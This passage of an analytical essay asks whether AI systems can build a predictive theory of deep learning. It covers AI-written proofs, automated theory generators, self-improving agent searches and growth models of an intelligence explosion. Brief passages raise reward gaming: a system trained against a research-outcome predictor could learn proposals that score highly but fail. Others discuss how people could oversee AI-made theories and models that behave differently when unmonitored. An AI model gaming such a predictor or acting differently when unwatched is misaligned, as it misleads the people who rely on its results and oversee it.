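| Best known schedule | $T^{-1.27}$ | 37 times |
| Limit proved by Ma and Chen | $T^{-1.93}$ | 10.8 times |
| Momentum | $T^{-2}$ | 10 times |

The theorem therefore rules out only schedules that would need between 10 and 10.8 times as many steps. It settles a question of principle but leaves open the much wider range from 10.8 to 37. It also gives engineers nothing new to try, since the practical discovery, the use of long steps, came earlier.

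### How reliable are the proofs?

In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a group of machine learning theorists describe using AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks, which they say would normally have taken months. They already knew the outline of the proofs. A typical prompt stated a theorem they believed and gave a rough reason why it should hold, and the agent supplied exact definitions and the missing steps. The agent also proved a small result they had not known, which simplified their argument. They say AI systems have contributed key ideas to more recent papers.

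But perhaps a quarter of the proofs were wrong. If a theory rested on ten such proofs, with independent errors that nobody corrected, the chance that all ten were right would be about 6%. The theorists still find the tools extremely useful, because an expert who spots a mistake can often get the agent to repair it. They warn that without such an expert, building on the error often leads to a dead end.

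A computer can also check every logical step of a proof once someone has translated it into Lean, a programming language for proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and it had used Lean for many of them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results that it judged significant. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

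About half the results came out without full verification, according to an OpenAI representative quoted by Retraction Watch and cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says that a single prompt to a single agent produced nearly every paper, but it has not published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

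News reports on the release list algebra, geometry, number theory, logic and theoretical computer science among its subjects, but not learning theory. OpenAI's earlier selection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, doesn't name it either. Some of the results may still be useful to learning theorists, who borrow from many of these fields. If even half of the results are correct, an inability to prove theorems is unlikely to be what keeps AI systems from producing a theory of deep learning.

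### Why a proof is the easier half

A theorem can be true and still predict nothing about a real network, because the network may not meet its assumptions. The learning-rate theorem, for example, does not apply to neural networks because it assumes a convex loss, and theirs is not convex. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks using the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature $a$ rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there. The learning rate $\eta$ was then about $2/a$, which is also above the theorem's limit of $1.75/a$.

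The learning-curve theorem has a similar limit. For large $n$, the excess loss in the bell-curve example is close to $1/(2n)$, so ten times as much data reduces it tenfold. Language models gain much less from extra text. With an exponent of 1/3, near the values fitted to DeepMind's runs, ten times as much text roughly halves the reducible loss. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the true distribution belongs to a simple family the model can represent exactly, and nobody knows such a family for human language. Sellke and Yin describe research on scaling laws as largely separate from their subject.

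The hard part of building a predictive theory is therefore finding good assumptions. Cagnetta and colleagues needed only a few lines of algebra to derive a scaling exponent from the statistics of text. Their contribution was the idea that a model's error comes mostly from words too far back for it to use, and the measurements that supported this idea.

Four linguists make the same point about their own field in *Co-Linguistics* (Chemla, Spector and colleagues, 2026). They argue that proving new theorems is rarely a linguist's goal, and that the hard part is finding the set of axioms that best accounts for the facts.

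Faster proofs speed up research, but only up to a point. Suppose a theoretical project takes twelve weeks, with four spent on proofs and eight on finding assumptions and testing them. If an AI system made the proofs instant, the project would take eight weeks, and research would go 1.5 times as fast. For a much larger speedup, the AI system would have to find and test the assumptions too.

### Fitting laws to measurements

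Computers have fitted formulas to data for decades. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to the 1980s and mentions a 2023 system that rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. Language models can now propose the formulas, and a program can score each one against the data.

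Scaling laws are harder to find this way, because engineers need them to hold for runs much larger than any in the data. Suppose three small training runs use 1, 2 and 4 units of text and end with losses of 3.00, 2.81 and 2.66. Here are two formulas that an automated search might return:

| Formula | Largest error on the small runs | Predicted loss with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| $2 + D^{-0.3}$ | below 0.1% | 2.13 |
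| $3D^{-0.087}$ | about 0.5% | 1.64 |

The first formula fits better, but ordinary variation between runs could easily make the second fit better instead. Only the first gives the loss a lowest possible value. A person who knows that no model can predict text perfectly would therefore reject the second without further data. A program that only measures fit would need to test both formulas on larger runs that were not used in the fitting.

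Fitting scaling laws is a natural task to automate because the results are easy to grade. An AI system can propose thousands of formulas, and anyone can check which one best predicts training runs the system hasn't seen. Most scientific fields can't test their theories this easily. But the larger runs still take compute, and formulas that people fitted to small runs, including Chinchilla's, have become less accurate at larger scales. An AI system that fits formulas faster will have the same problem unless it also chooses better experiments.

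Researchers need to explain why a fitted law holds before they can know where it will stop holding. Several teams have tried to get AI systems to propose such explanations.

### Proposing new theories

Theorizer, a system that Jansen and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI, generates theories from papers. A user gives it a topic, such as memory in language models. The system finds up to 100 relevant papers, selects which variables and results to collect, and uses a cheap language model to extract them from each paper. A stronger model then writes theories from the extracted results and revises them. Each theory contains one or more laws, the conditions under which each law should hold, and the evidence for it. A law can be an equation or a statement such as "A increases B".

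The team gave Theorizer 100 topics from AI and language research, and it produced 2,856 theories based on 13,744 papers. Running new experiments on all the theories would have been far too expensive, so the team limited Theorizer to knowledge available up to June 2025 and checked its theories against later papers. Another language model turned each law in the theories into about five predictions and searched for papers from July to December 2025 that had tested them. It then judged whether each paper supported the prediction, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. To count as a test, a paper had to report a specified comparison, such as translation quality with and without a given technique.

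The team compared theories the model wrote from papers with theories it wrote from memory. They also compared prompting for accuracy with prompting for novelty.

| Prompt asked for | Knowledge used | Relevant evidence that supported the laws | Laws that any later paper had tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% |
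| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% |

The figures near 90% are hard to interpret because safe predictions, such as that a larger model will do better, would also score well, and because researchers publish positive results more often than negative ones. A language model compared a sample of the accurate, paper-based laws with their source papers and classified only 36% as describing a new effect. Many others extended a known result to new conditions.

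The novel theories matter more for the claim about automated theory, because theory leads practice only when it predicts something engineers don't already expect. Reading papers raised the share of supporting evidence for these theories from 34% to 61%, but 84% of these laws had not been tested. The model was also overconfident about them. On average, it gave its novel laws a 76% chance of being true when they were based on papers and 67% when they came from memory. Jansen and colleagues caution that some of the gap may exist because the new predictions had so rarely been tested.

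The test also set a lower standard than engineering requires. In the team's own example, the prediction that a technique improves translation counts as correct if scores go up, but a laboratory choosing between two designs needs to know how much they will go up.

Generating more theories doesn't solve the problem either. When the team repeatedly asked the system about one topic, almost all the new theories it wrote from memory were soon duplicates. Giving it papers to draw on reduced the repetition but cost nearly seven times as much. The number of theories a system generates may therefore be much larger than the number of distinct ideas in them.

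Chemla and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a new theory solved a specific problem. Spector had a theory of when a pronoun can refer to something in the same sentence. It worked when the pronoun came second, as in "There is a bathroom and it is upstairs", but could not explain why people also accept "Either it is upstairs, or there isn't a bathroom", where the pronoun comes first. Spector found this hard to fix without losing the theory's correct predictions. Using OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, the linguists found a revision that covers both cases and seems no more complicated than the original. The revision borrows an idea from another linguist's theory, and Chemla and colleagues describe their case studies as provisional. Still, the AI system helped change the theory's assumptions, which is the part of building a theory that proof does not cover.

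### Why learning theory may suit automation

Theorizer depended on other researchers to publish relevant experiments, whereas an AI system that studied neural networks could run its own. As Simon and colleagues point out, the equations that govern training are fully explicit, and researchers can easily repeat an experiment with one change. A linguist testing a theory of pronouns eventually has to ask people. Chemla and colleagues note that when language models are the subject, a machine could collect all the data, so the whole cycle of proposing and testing theories might run without human participants.

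The work of Cagnetta and colleagues shows what such a cycle would look like, because they did every step on a computer, from measuring the text to training the small transformers that tested the prediction. An AI system could repeat the procedure on hundreds of collections of text, find where the prediction fails, and change the assumptions.

Fast experiments would also make it easier to rule out theories that match the data by chance. If a machine tests 1,000 wrong theories and each has a 1% chance of matching a measured exponent by accident, about ten will pass. A second, independent test with the same 1% chance would leave 0.1 on average. Researchers can retest every success overnight with small networks, which few could do in a field where each experiment takes months.

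One reason for caution is that engineers mostly want predictions about large networks, which take much more compute to test than small ones. Another is that AI systems make mistakes when they run experiments. Jansen and colleagues cite their earlier system, CodeScientist, which ran experiments by writing code. When a human expert examined its discoveries, only 30% passed a code review and a replication. An automated cycle with that error rate would often revise a theory because of a software bug. Agents that improve training code by trial and error are less exposed to this problem, because a faster training run is useful even if nobody knows why it is faster.

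### Choosing the question

People chose the question in nearly all of these examples. Bubeck picked the paper. Sellke and Yin gave their model a problem from articles published in 2019 and 2021. Ma and Chen worked on a question that human researchers had raised. OpenAI posed the 4,000 problems behind its manuscripts. The theorists who used agents for their 50-page paper say that the models "still dont know what is interesting or useful".

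*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) gave its system more freedom. In one experiment, the only human guidance was to "improve gradient descent in machine learning". The system turned this into a list of mathematical statements to work on. The first two, which people had proved that same year, were that loss curves are convex for learning rates up to $1.75/a$ and may not be convex above that. Another was that no learning rate guarantees a convex curve when the gradients are inaccurate. Extending the results to inaccurate gradients is a sensible next step for a mathematician, but it has little to do with improving gradient descent for people who train networks.

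Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who uses AI to look for patterns in mathematical data, describes a stricter standard called the Birch Test. To pass, an AI discovery must be automatic, meaning that no person chose the data, the literature or the algorithm, and it must also mean something to a human expert and matter to the field (He, 2025, *Mathematics*). In November 2025, he thought three results, all in mathematics or fluid dynamics, had arguably come close but none had passed.

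For learning theory, the last requirement might be easier to automate than He's standard suggests. Pure mathematicians have to judge which theorems are deep, but an AI system could rank questions about learning as an engineer would, by estimating how much compute each prediction would save. This only works for questions somebody has already thought of. Nobody could have estimated the savings from hyperparameter transfer before Yang and Hu had the idea of comparing networks of different widths under different scaling rules. People would still have to supply such ideas, or AI systems would have to get better at finding them.

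### Could people follow the theory?

Some AI-made proofs are easy to read. GPT-5's argument about learning rates takes less than a page, and Bubeck described it as a more standard version of the proof in the first draft. The October manuscripts are harder to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". OpenAI has promised clearer explanations in future releases.

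An engineer may not need to understand a theory to use it. If an AI system supplies a formula for the learning rate, and the formula works on twenty models in a row, most laboratories will use it on the next one. But if a new architecture violates the theory's assumptions, an engineer who can't understand those assumptions will find out only when a training run fails.

Readability also bears on the objection that building a theory now is pointless because AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved while AI assists them, and that people need a readable theory to oversee AI systems.

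The point about usefulness is right, but it doesn't settle whether ten years of training in the subject will be worthwhile for a young researcher. The forecast about human experts fits the record for choosing questions and assumptions, but it fits the record for proof less well, since Sellke and Yin contributed no mathematical ideas. The theorists who wrote with agents worry about where future experts will come from. Doctoral students have traditionally developed judgement by struggling through technical arguments, and agents now do much of that work.

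The argument from oversight is the strongest, because it holds even if AI systems become better theorists than people. Suppose an AI system recommends a new training method and supplies a theory that predicts a lower loss. The people responsible for the model still need to know what else the method might change, such as how the model behaves when nobody is monitoring it. If they can't follow the theory, they have to rely on the system that wrote it or on another AI system.

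People wouldn't need to read every line of a proof, though. Chemla and colleagues explain that Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a person still has to check that the formal assumptions match what the theorist meant. For a theory of deep learning, someone would also have to check that the assumptions describe real networks. A thousand-page proof might therefore be acceptable if its assumptions and predictions fit on one page. If the assumptions ran to a thousand pages, Lean could still check the proof, but people could not judge whether the theory applied to the model they were about to train.

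## Does automated AI research need theory, or is trial and error enough?

A laboratory would not have to judge a machine-made theory if it did not use one. AI agents could propose changes, test them and keep whatever works, without anyone knowing why it works. Trial and error is the strongest rival to the claim about automated theory, because AI systems can already do each of those steps and testing a real network requires no assumptions about how real networks behave. If trial and error is as fast as research guided by theory, the third premise is false.

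### Proof and testing

Two designs for a self-improving machine, published 22 years apart, take opposite sides. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of the program acts on the world by some ordinary method, and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function $u$, which measures the reward the program can expect over the rest of its life. It tries pairs of a rewrite and a proof until it proves that

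$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current code})$$

The program then makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. A proof in favor of a change therefore shows that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

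The design stayed impractical partly because its search is slow. At first, the machine divides its time among possible proof-writing programs, giving shorter programs more. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the machine will take roughly three trillion years to finish running it. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can first prove that some change would speed up its search, but it has to find that proof by the same slow method.

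The axioms are a deeper problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets an extra tool. The tool looks useful but may only confuse the underlying language model, depending on how that model was trained. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms about how trained networks behave, and nobody has that predictive theory. Engineers make useful changes without proof all the time, by testing them. This weakens Schmidhuber's argument that the limits of proof should not worry anyone because people can't do much either when no proof exists that a change is useful. His own earlier programs did something similar to testing. His *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) describes work from 1994 onwards on programs that modified themselves under a rule designed to keep raising their reward per unit of time.

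The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few new versions. The chosen agent reads its test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code.

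After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were practical, such as replacing a single piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

Picking the best of many versions by their test scores exaggerates the gain, but two checks suggest that most of it was real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a test the search had never used, which was twice the starting agent's score. When the researchers put a newer language model into both agents, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

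Still, the language model never changed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining it for future work because of the compute required. Even without retraining, the 80 versions took about two weeks with two in progress at a time, or around eight hours per version. A single training run for a leading model can take months.

Two later systems still rely on tests but have moved some way back towards Schmidhuber's ideal. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. That is closer to the inequality above, in which the value of a change includes the later changes it makes possible. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

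### Loops that improve training

Karpathy's autoresearch, a five-minute training loop run by an AI agent, uses trial and error to improve training. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained in 11% less time. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) adds that the agent had worked on a 12-layer model and the larger one had 24 layers. The time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. About 3% of the trials succeeded, and each success saved about 0.6% of the training time on average.

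Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies have used for years. He answered that his agent is far more powerful than those older methods because it can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online.

Other searches have produced more than fine tuning. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), Socher, a co-founder of the AI company Recursive, describes running his own system on the same small model. The system reduced the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text from 0.93 to 0.91, partly by giving the network extra lookup tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. It also cut the record in the speed contest for which Jordan built Muon by more than two seconds, to 70 seconds. That is a gain of about 3%, while Muon had improved the record by a factor of 1.35. The comparison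 puts the system at a disadvantage, because people had already spent more than a year removing the easier inefficiencies.

Google has used such a search on its main models, Gemini. Its system AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores each version. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By these figures, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve had no details of the hardware, only measured running times, and still beat designs by human experts.

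*ASI-Evolve* (2026) provides evidence that search can find better architectures and data. Its system reads earlier work, designs an experiment, runs it and analyses the result before the next attempt. It found 105 new designs for linear attention, which lets a language model compare words in long texts with less computation. The best design beat an established one, DeltaNet, by 0.97 points on average, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements. The system's method for selecting training text raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, and scores on the MMLU exam by more than 18. This result counts strongly in favour of search, because developers most need predictions when choosing data, and theorists can offer least there.

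Engineers and researchers Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals have founded a company, Discovery Loop, on this approach. It plans to automate the whole experimental cycle and run thousands of experiments in parallel, starting with machine learning and applying the results to its own systems. The company expects to be able to solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes", and its published plan does not mention theory.

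### Predicting which ideas will work

A laboratory with more ideas than compute could also train a model to predict which ones will succeed. The model would learn from past results, much as an experienced researcher does. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that language models could predict the results of neuroscience studies better than experts could.

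Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested the idea on AI research. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which method won on more benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers from before June 2024. On 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after that date, it chose correctly 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did about as well as chance.

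The comparison with people used 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers with experience of the topic voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), against 29 (64.4%) for the trained model. Even the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have got 27. With so few pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain. The 77% on the full set is much more precise, but no experts attempted that set.

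Judgement like this could save a lot of compute. Suppose a laboratory has eight ideas but only enough compute to test one. If it picks at random, it has a one-in-eight chance of testing the best. If the model instead compares the ideas two at a time in a knockout contest, the best idea has to win three comparisons. Assuming independent errors, it does so 46% of the time at 77% accuracy, nearly four times as often as with a random pick, and 27% of the time at 64.4% accuracy.

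A model can also learn to propose better trials. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained a language model on programs that had been run and scored across thousands of machine learning tasks. The training raised the model's average share of medals on a benchmark of machine learning competitions from 39% to 61%, with the same search procedure used before and after.

It is less certain whether better guesses speed up a whole research programme. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small, specially trained models can match or beat leading models at such forecasts, but it did not measure how much these models help researchers who use them to choose ideas.

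### Is an unexplained prediction enough?

If the only decision is which of two familiar ideas to test first, an accurate predictor is almost as useful as a theory. It raises the share of trials that succeed, and the engineer saves the same compute whether or not anyone can explain the forecast. Wen and colleagues got their best results by training their model on outcomes alone, which gave 77% accuracy, compared with 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. They suspect that the reasoning was unsound, since it came from a model that began near chance.

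The differences appear in cases unlike the past ones. In the one-parameter toy model, the best learning rate is $1/a$. A predictor that has seen thousands of sweeps with $a$ between 5 and 10 might learn that rates from 0.1 to 0.2 work best. If it then suggests 0.1 for $a = 80$, each step will multiply the error by −7, while the formula still gives the right rate. A flexible predictor might have discovered the formula on its own, but an engineer couldn't tell from its accuracy for $a$ between 5 and 10.

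Wen and colleagues tested their model on ideas newer than its training data, and it still scored 63.6% on unpublished projects. But these ideas came from the same research community and mostly concerned similar systems. The model also needed thousands of comparisons that people had already run. Yang and Hu, by contrast, derived their scaling rule for wide networks before any such set of results existed.

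Using the predictor to generate ideas as well as rank them, as Wen and colleagues suggest, creates another difficulty. An AI system rewarded for proposals that the predictor rates highly may learn to write ones that get high ratings but fail in practice. The researchers found that adding the names of famous laboratories to weaker ideas did not mislead the predictor, and that longer descriptions changed its predictions only slightly. Training a system against the predictor would search for weaknesses far more persistently than those checks did.

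Some explanation is possible without a general theory. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a network's internal state during training, works out what the network is failing to learn and inserts a short program as a new layer. One network had learned to run classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed at the sizes in between. With the added layers, its accuracy on the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%. These are the company's own early results. A diagnosis like this can help repair one network, but it doesn't predict how the next will behave.

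### The bitter lesson

Even if theory is possible, the history of AI suggests that effort spent on it may be wasted. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years the most effective methods have been general ones that use more computation. Chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Sutton argues that human knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while search and learning kept improving as computation became cheaper.

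Sutton's cases do not quite show that AI research will follow the same pattern, with theories of learning helping for a while and then being outperformed by machines that simply run more experiments. The knowledge that failed in his cases was about the subject matter, such as the shape of the human vocal tract. Scaling laws and μP, the rule for carrying settings from narrow networks to wide ones, contain no linguistics. Engineers use them to train larger models efficiently, and so to use more computation, as Sutton recommends.

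Sutton also wants AI agents "that can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. An agent that finds a theory of training through its own search would meet that standard. The bitter lesson is therefore a stronger argument against people working out the theory by hand than against automated theory.

Whether trial and error is enough also depends on how much computation each trial takes. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks for what range of problems Sutton's lesson holds. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and each game has a clear winner. An AI laboratory can do something similar with five-minute training runs, but not with its largest model. As computation gets cheaper, laboratories train larger models, so a full-size run still uses a large part of their computing capacity.

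### What search can miss

A search that keeps only immediate improvements can overlook changes that work together. Suppose two changes each raise the loss by 0.01 on their own but lower it by 0.05 together. A loop that tests them one at a time rejects both. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of earlier agents partly solves this problem. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a search that always kept the higher score would have dropped them. An agent can also try both changes at once, but it needs some reason to choose that pair from thousands of others.

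Search can also favour designs that score well by chance. If 100 equally good designs have test scores that typically vary by about 0.4 points at random, the highest score will be about 1 point above the average. Retesting the winner would expose this, if researchers remember to do it, but a design can also suit the test too closely in ways that a retest won't reveal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers describe a typical workflow in which they ran a small search, checked the results on measures the search had not optimised, and had to find out why results on those measures lagged behind.

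The time limit also affects which changes score well. The New Guard, a website, ran autoresearch on a laptop's graphics chip for 127 experiments. Every sophisticated technique made the results worse, and only making the model faster helped. This is probably because a slow chip can process little text in five minutes, so any change that lets the model train on more text improves the score. Someone training a model for a month might need the techniques that the agent rejected.

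For large models, the biggest question is whether results from small models carry over. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over from 12 layers to 24, but leading models are many thousands of times larger. He proposes having a swarm of agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas at 1 unit of compute each, the best 100 at 10 units each, the best 10 at 100 units each and the best one at 1,000 units. These tests would use 4,000 units in total, while testing every idea at full size would use a million.

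Testing ideas on small models first works very well if small models rank ideas in roughly the same order as large ones do. An idea that helps only large models will fail the first test and never be tried on a large one. The ranking can also mislead when researchers tune the small models badly, as happened with OpenAI's 2020 scaling rule. A theory of scale is therefore useful for automated search too, because the agents' small experiments are only as informative as the rule that relates them to large ones.

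Theorists can also rule out whole families of designs at once, as Yang and Hu did with their proof about μP. Because the proof's assumptions are explicit, engineers know what to check in a new design. But the assumptions can be too strict, and a laboratory that trusted them completely would never have tried the better rules that Everett and colleagues later found.

### Counting the trials

A simple count shows how much a correct rule can save. An engineer has ten settings to choose, with five possible values for each. If the settings didn't interact, the engineer could tune them one at a time in 41 trials, five for the first setting and four new ones for each of the other nine. If they all interact, the best value of each may depend on the rest, and only a test of every combination is certain to find the best one:

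$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

Now suppose a theory supplies a rule that fixes six of the settings once the engineer has chosen the other four. Only $5^4 = 625$ combinations remain. At five minutes per trial on one machine, the times are:

| Search | Trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 9,765,625 | 93 years |
| A search ten times as efficient | about 977,000 | 9 years |
| Every combination the rule allows | 625 | 2.2 days |

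The middle row is there because hardly anyone tests every combination. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* notes that smarter methods often need only about a tenth as much compute as a plain sweep.

Random search can do even better than that if the engineer will accept a good result instead of the best one. If 1% of all combinations are good enough, 300 random trials have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the engineer hardly needs the rule. If only ten combinations in the whole set are good enough, random search needs about 3 million trials for the same chance. If all ten obey the rule, about 190 trials among the 625 combinations that obey it are enough. Theory is therefore most useful when good designs are rare and each trial is expensive.

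This assumes the rule is right. If the good combinations break it, the engineer can test all 625 that the rule allows and find none of them. It makes sense to spend some trials on combinations the rule forbids, since one clear success would show that the rule needs correcting.

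## When does faster research compound, and when does it fade?

A rule that cuts almost ten million trials to 625 speeds up one search. For progress to become self-reinforcing, each improvement must also make the next one come sooner, even as the easiest discoveries run out. Economists have an equation that combines these two effects and shows which kinds of theory would make a lasting difference.

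### The growth equation

Let $A$ be the level of AI software. If we measure it by algorithmic efficiency, $A$ doubles when a given performance takes half as much compute. Let $S$ be research effort, the number of researchers at work, whether people or AI systems. Software then grows at the rate

$$g = c\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. It may be lower, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's results. With $\lambda = 0.8$, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 74%. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the growth rate with the same researchers halves each time software doubles. Everything else that affects the yield of research, such as the share of trials that succeed,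 goes into $c$.

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published a model of this kind for whole economies in 1995. As long as people do the research, better software doesn't add researchers. Progress stays steady only if the number of researchers, growing at rate $g_S$, makes up for the rising difficulty:

$$\lambda\,g_S = \beta\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g}{g_S}$$

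Economists can use this to estimate $r$ from history. If software doubled twice in a period of steady progress while the number of researchers doubled once, $r$ is 2.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them, so $S = kA$ for some constant $k$, and

$$g = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so that $r$ is above 1, growth gets faster with every improvement. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If $r$ is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

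The equation ignores any shortage of experiment compute. It also treats better software as equivalent to more researchers, which is reasonable when the software makes AI systems cheaper to run. When it makes them more capable, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the improvement, and calls this assumption potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the researcher who led the first GPT models.

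The objection is especially serious for theory, because a million mediocre theorists might never have had the idea behind μP. But if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of average ones, a modest gain in ability could also add more to research than the equation assumes.

### Two kinds of gain from theory

A theory that saves a fixed share of trials raises $c$, while one that makes later discoveries easier lowers $\beta$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, so $r = 0.8$, and software is now growing at a rate that would double it every year. With today's $A$ set to 1, a change in $\beta$ has no immediate effect.

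| | Growth now | After 5 doublings of $A$ | After 10 doublings | Years for first 5 doublings | Years for next 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new theory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Theory doubles $c$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Theory lowers $\beta$ to 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Growth rates in the table are multiples of today's. Doubling $c$ doubles growth immediately, but each doubling of software then reduces growth by 13%, so after five doublings growth is back to today's rate. The laboratory is still better off than it would have been, because it reaches each level of software in half the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.6 has no immediate effect on growth, but it raises $r$ to 1.33, so growth doubles over the same five doublings of software.

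Both laboratories finish the first five doublings after 3.6 years, but by then one is slowing down and the other is speeding up. A laboratory's trend at that date would therefore show which kind of theory it had, but its total progress would not.

The theory that engineers already use looks much more like the first kind. Eliminating tuning in Yang's GPT-3 example would raise $c$ by about 7%, which would keep growth above its starting rate for only about half a doubling. A theory that ruled out nine in ten bad candidates could raise $c$ tenfold, but growth would still fall back to its starting rate after almost 17 doublings.

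The gains from theory compound only if theory becomes more useful as software improves. Suppose $c$ grows in proportion to $A^{0.4}$, so that theory raises the yield of research by another 32% with each doubling of software, or fourfold over five doublings. The equation then behaves as if $\beta$ had fallen from 1 to 0.6. No fixed rule can produce this growth, but a succession of theories might, if each opened up designs that the previous one could not reach.

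Better software supplies more AI theorists, but $S$ already includes them, so lowering $\beta$ to reflect their number would count the same gain twice. Automated theory lowers $\beta$ only if their discoveries also make each unit of later research more productive.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude on limited evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. They rely mainly on *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI.

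For each subfield, Ho and Whitfill took existing estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency had grown. They measured research effort by counting published papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, reasoning that this count also reflects how productive researchers are. They then used Bayesian inference to find the range of values of $r$ that fit both series.

Other researchers have made similar estimates with different data:

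| What improved | Central $r$ | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
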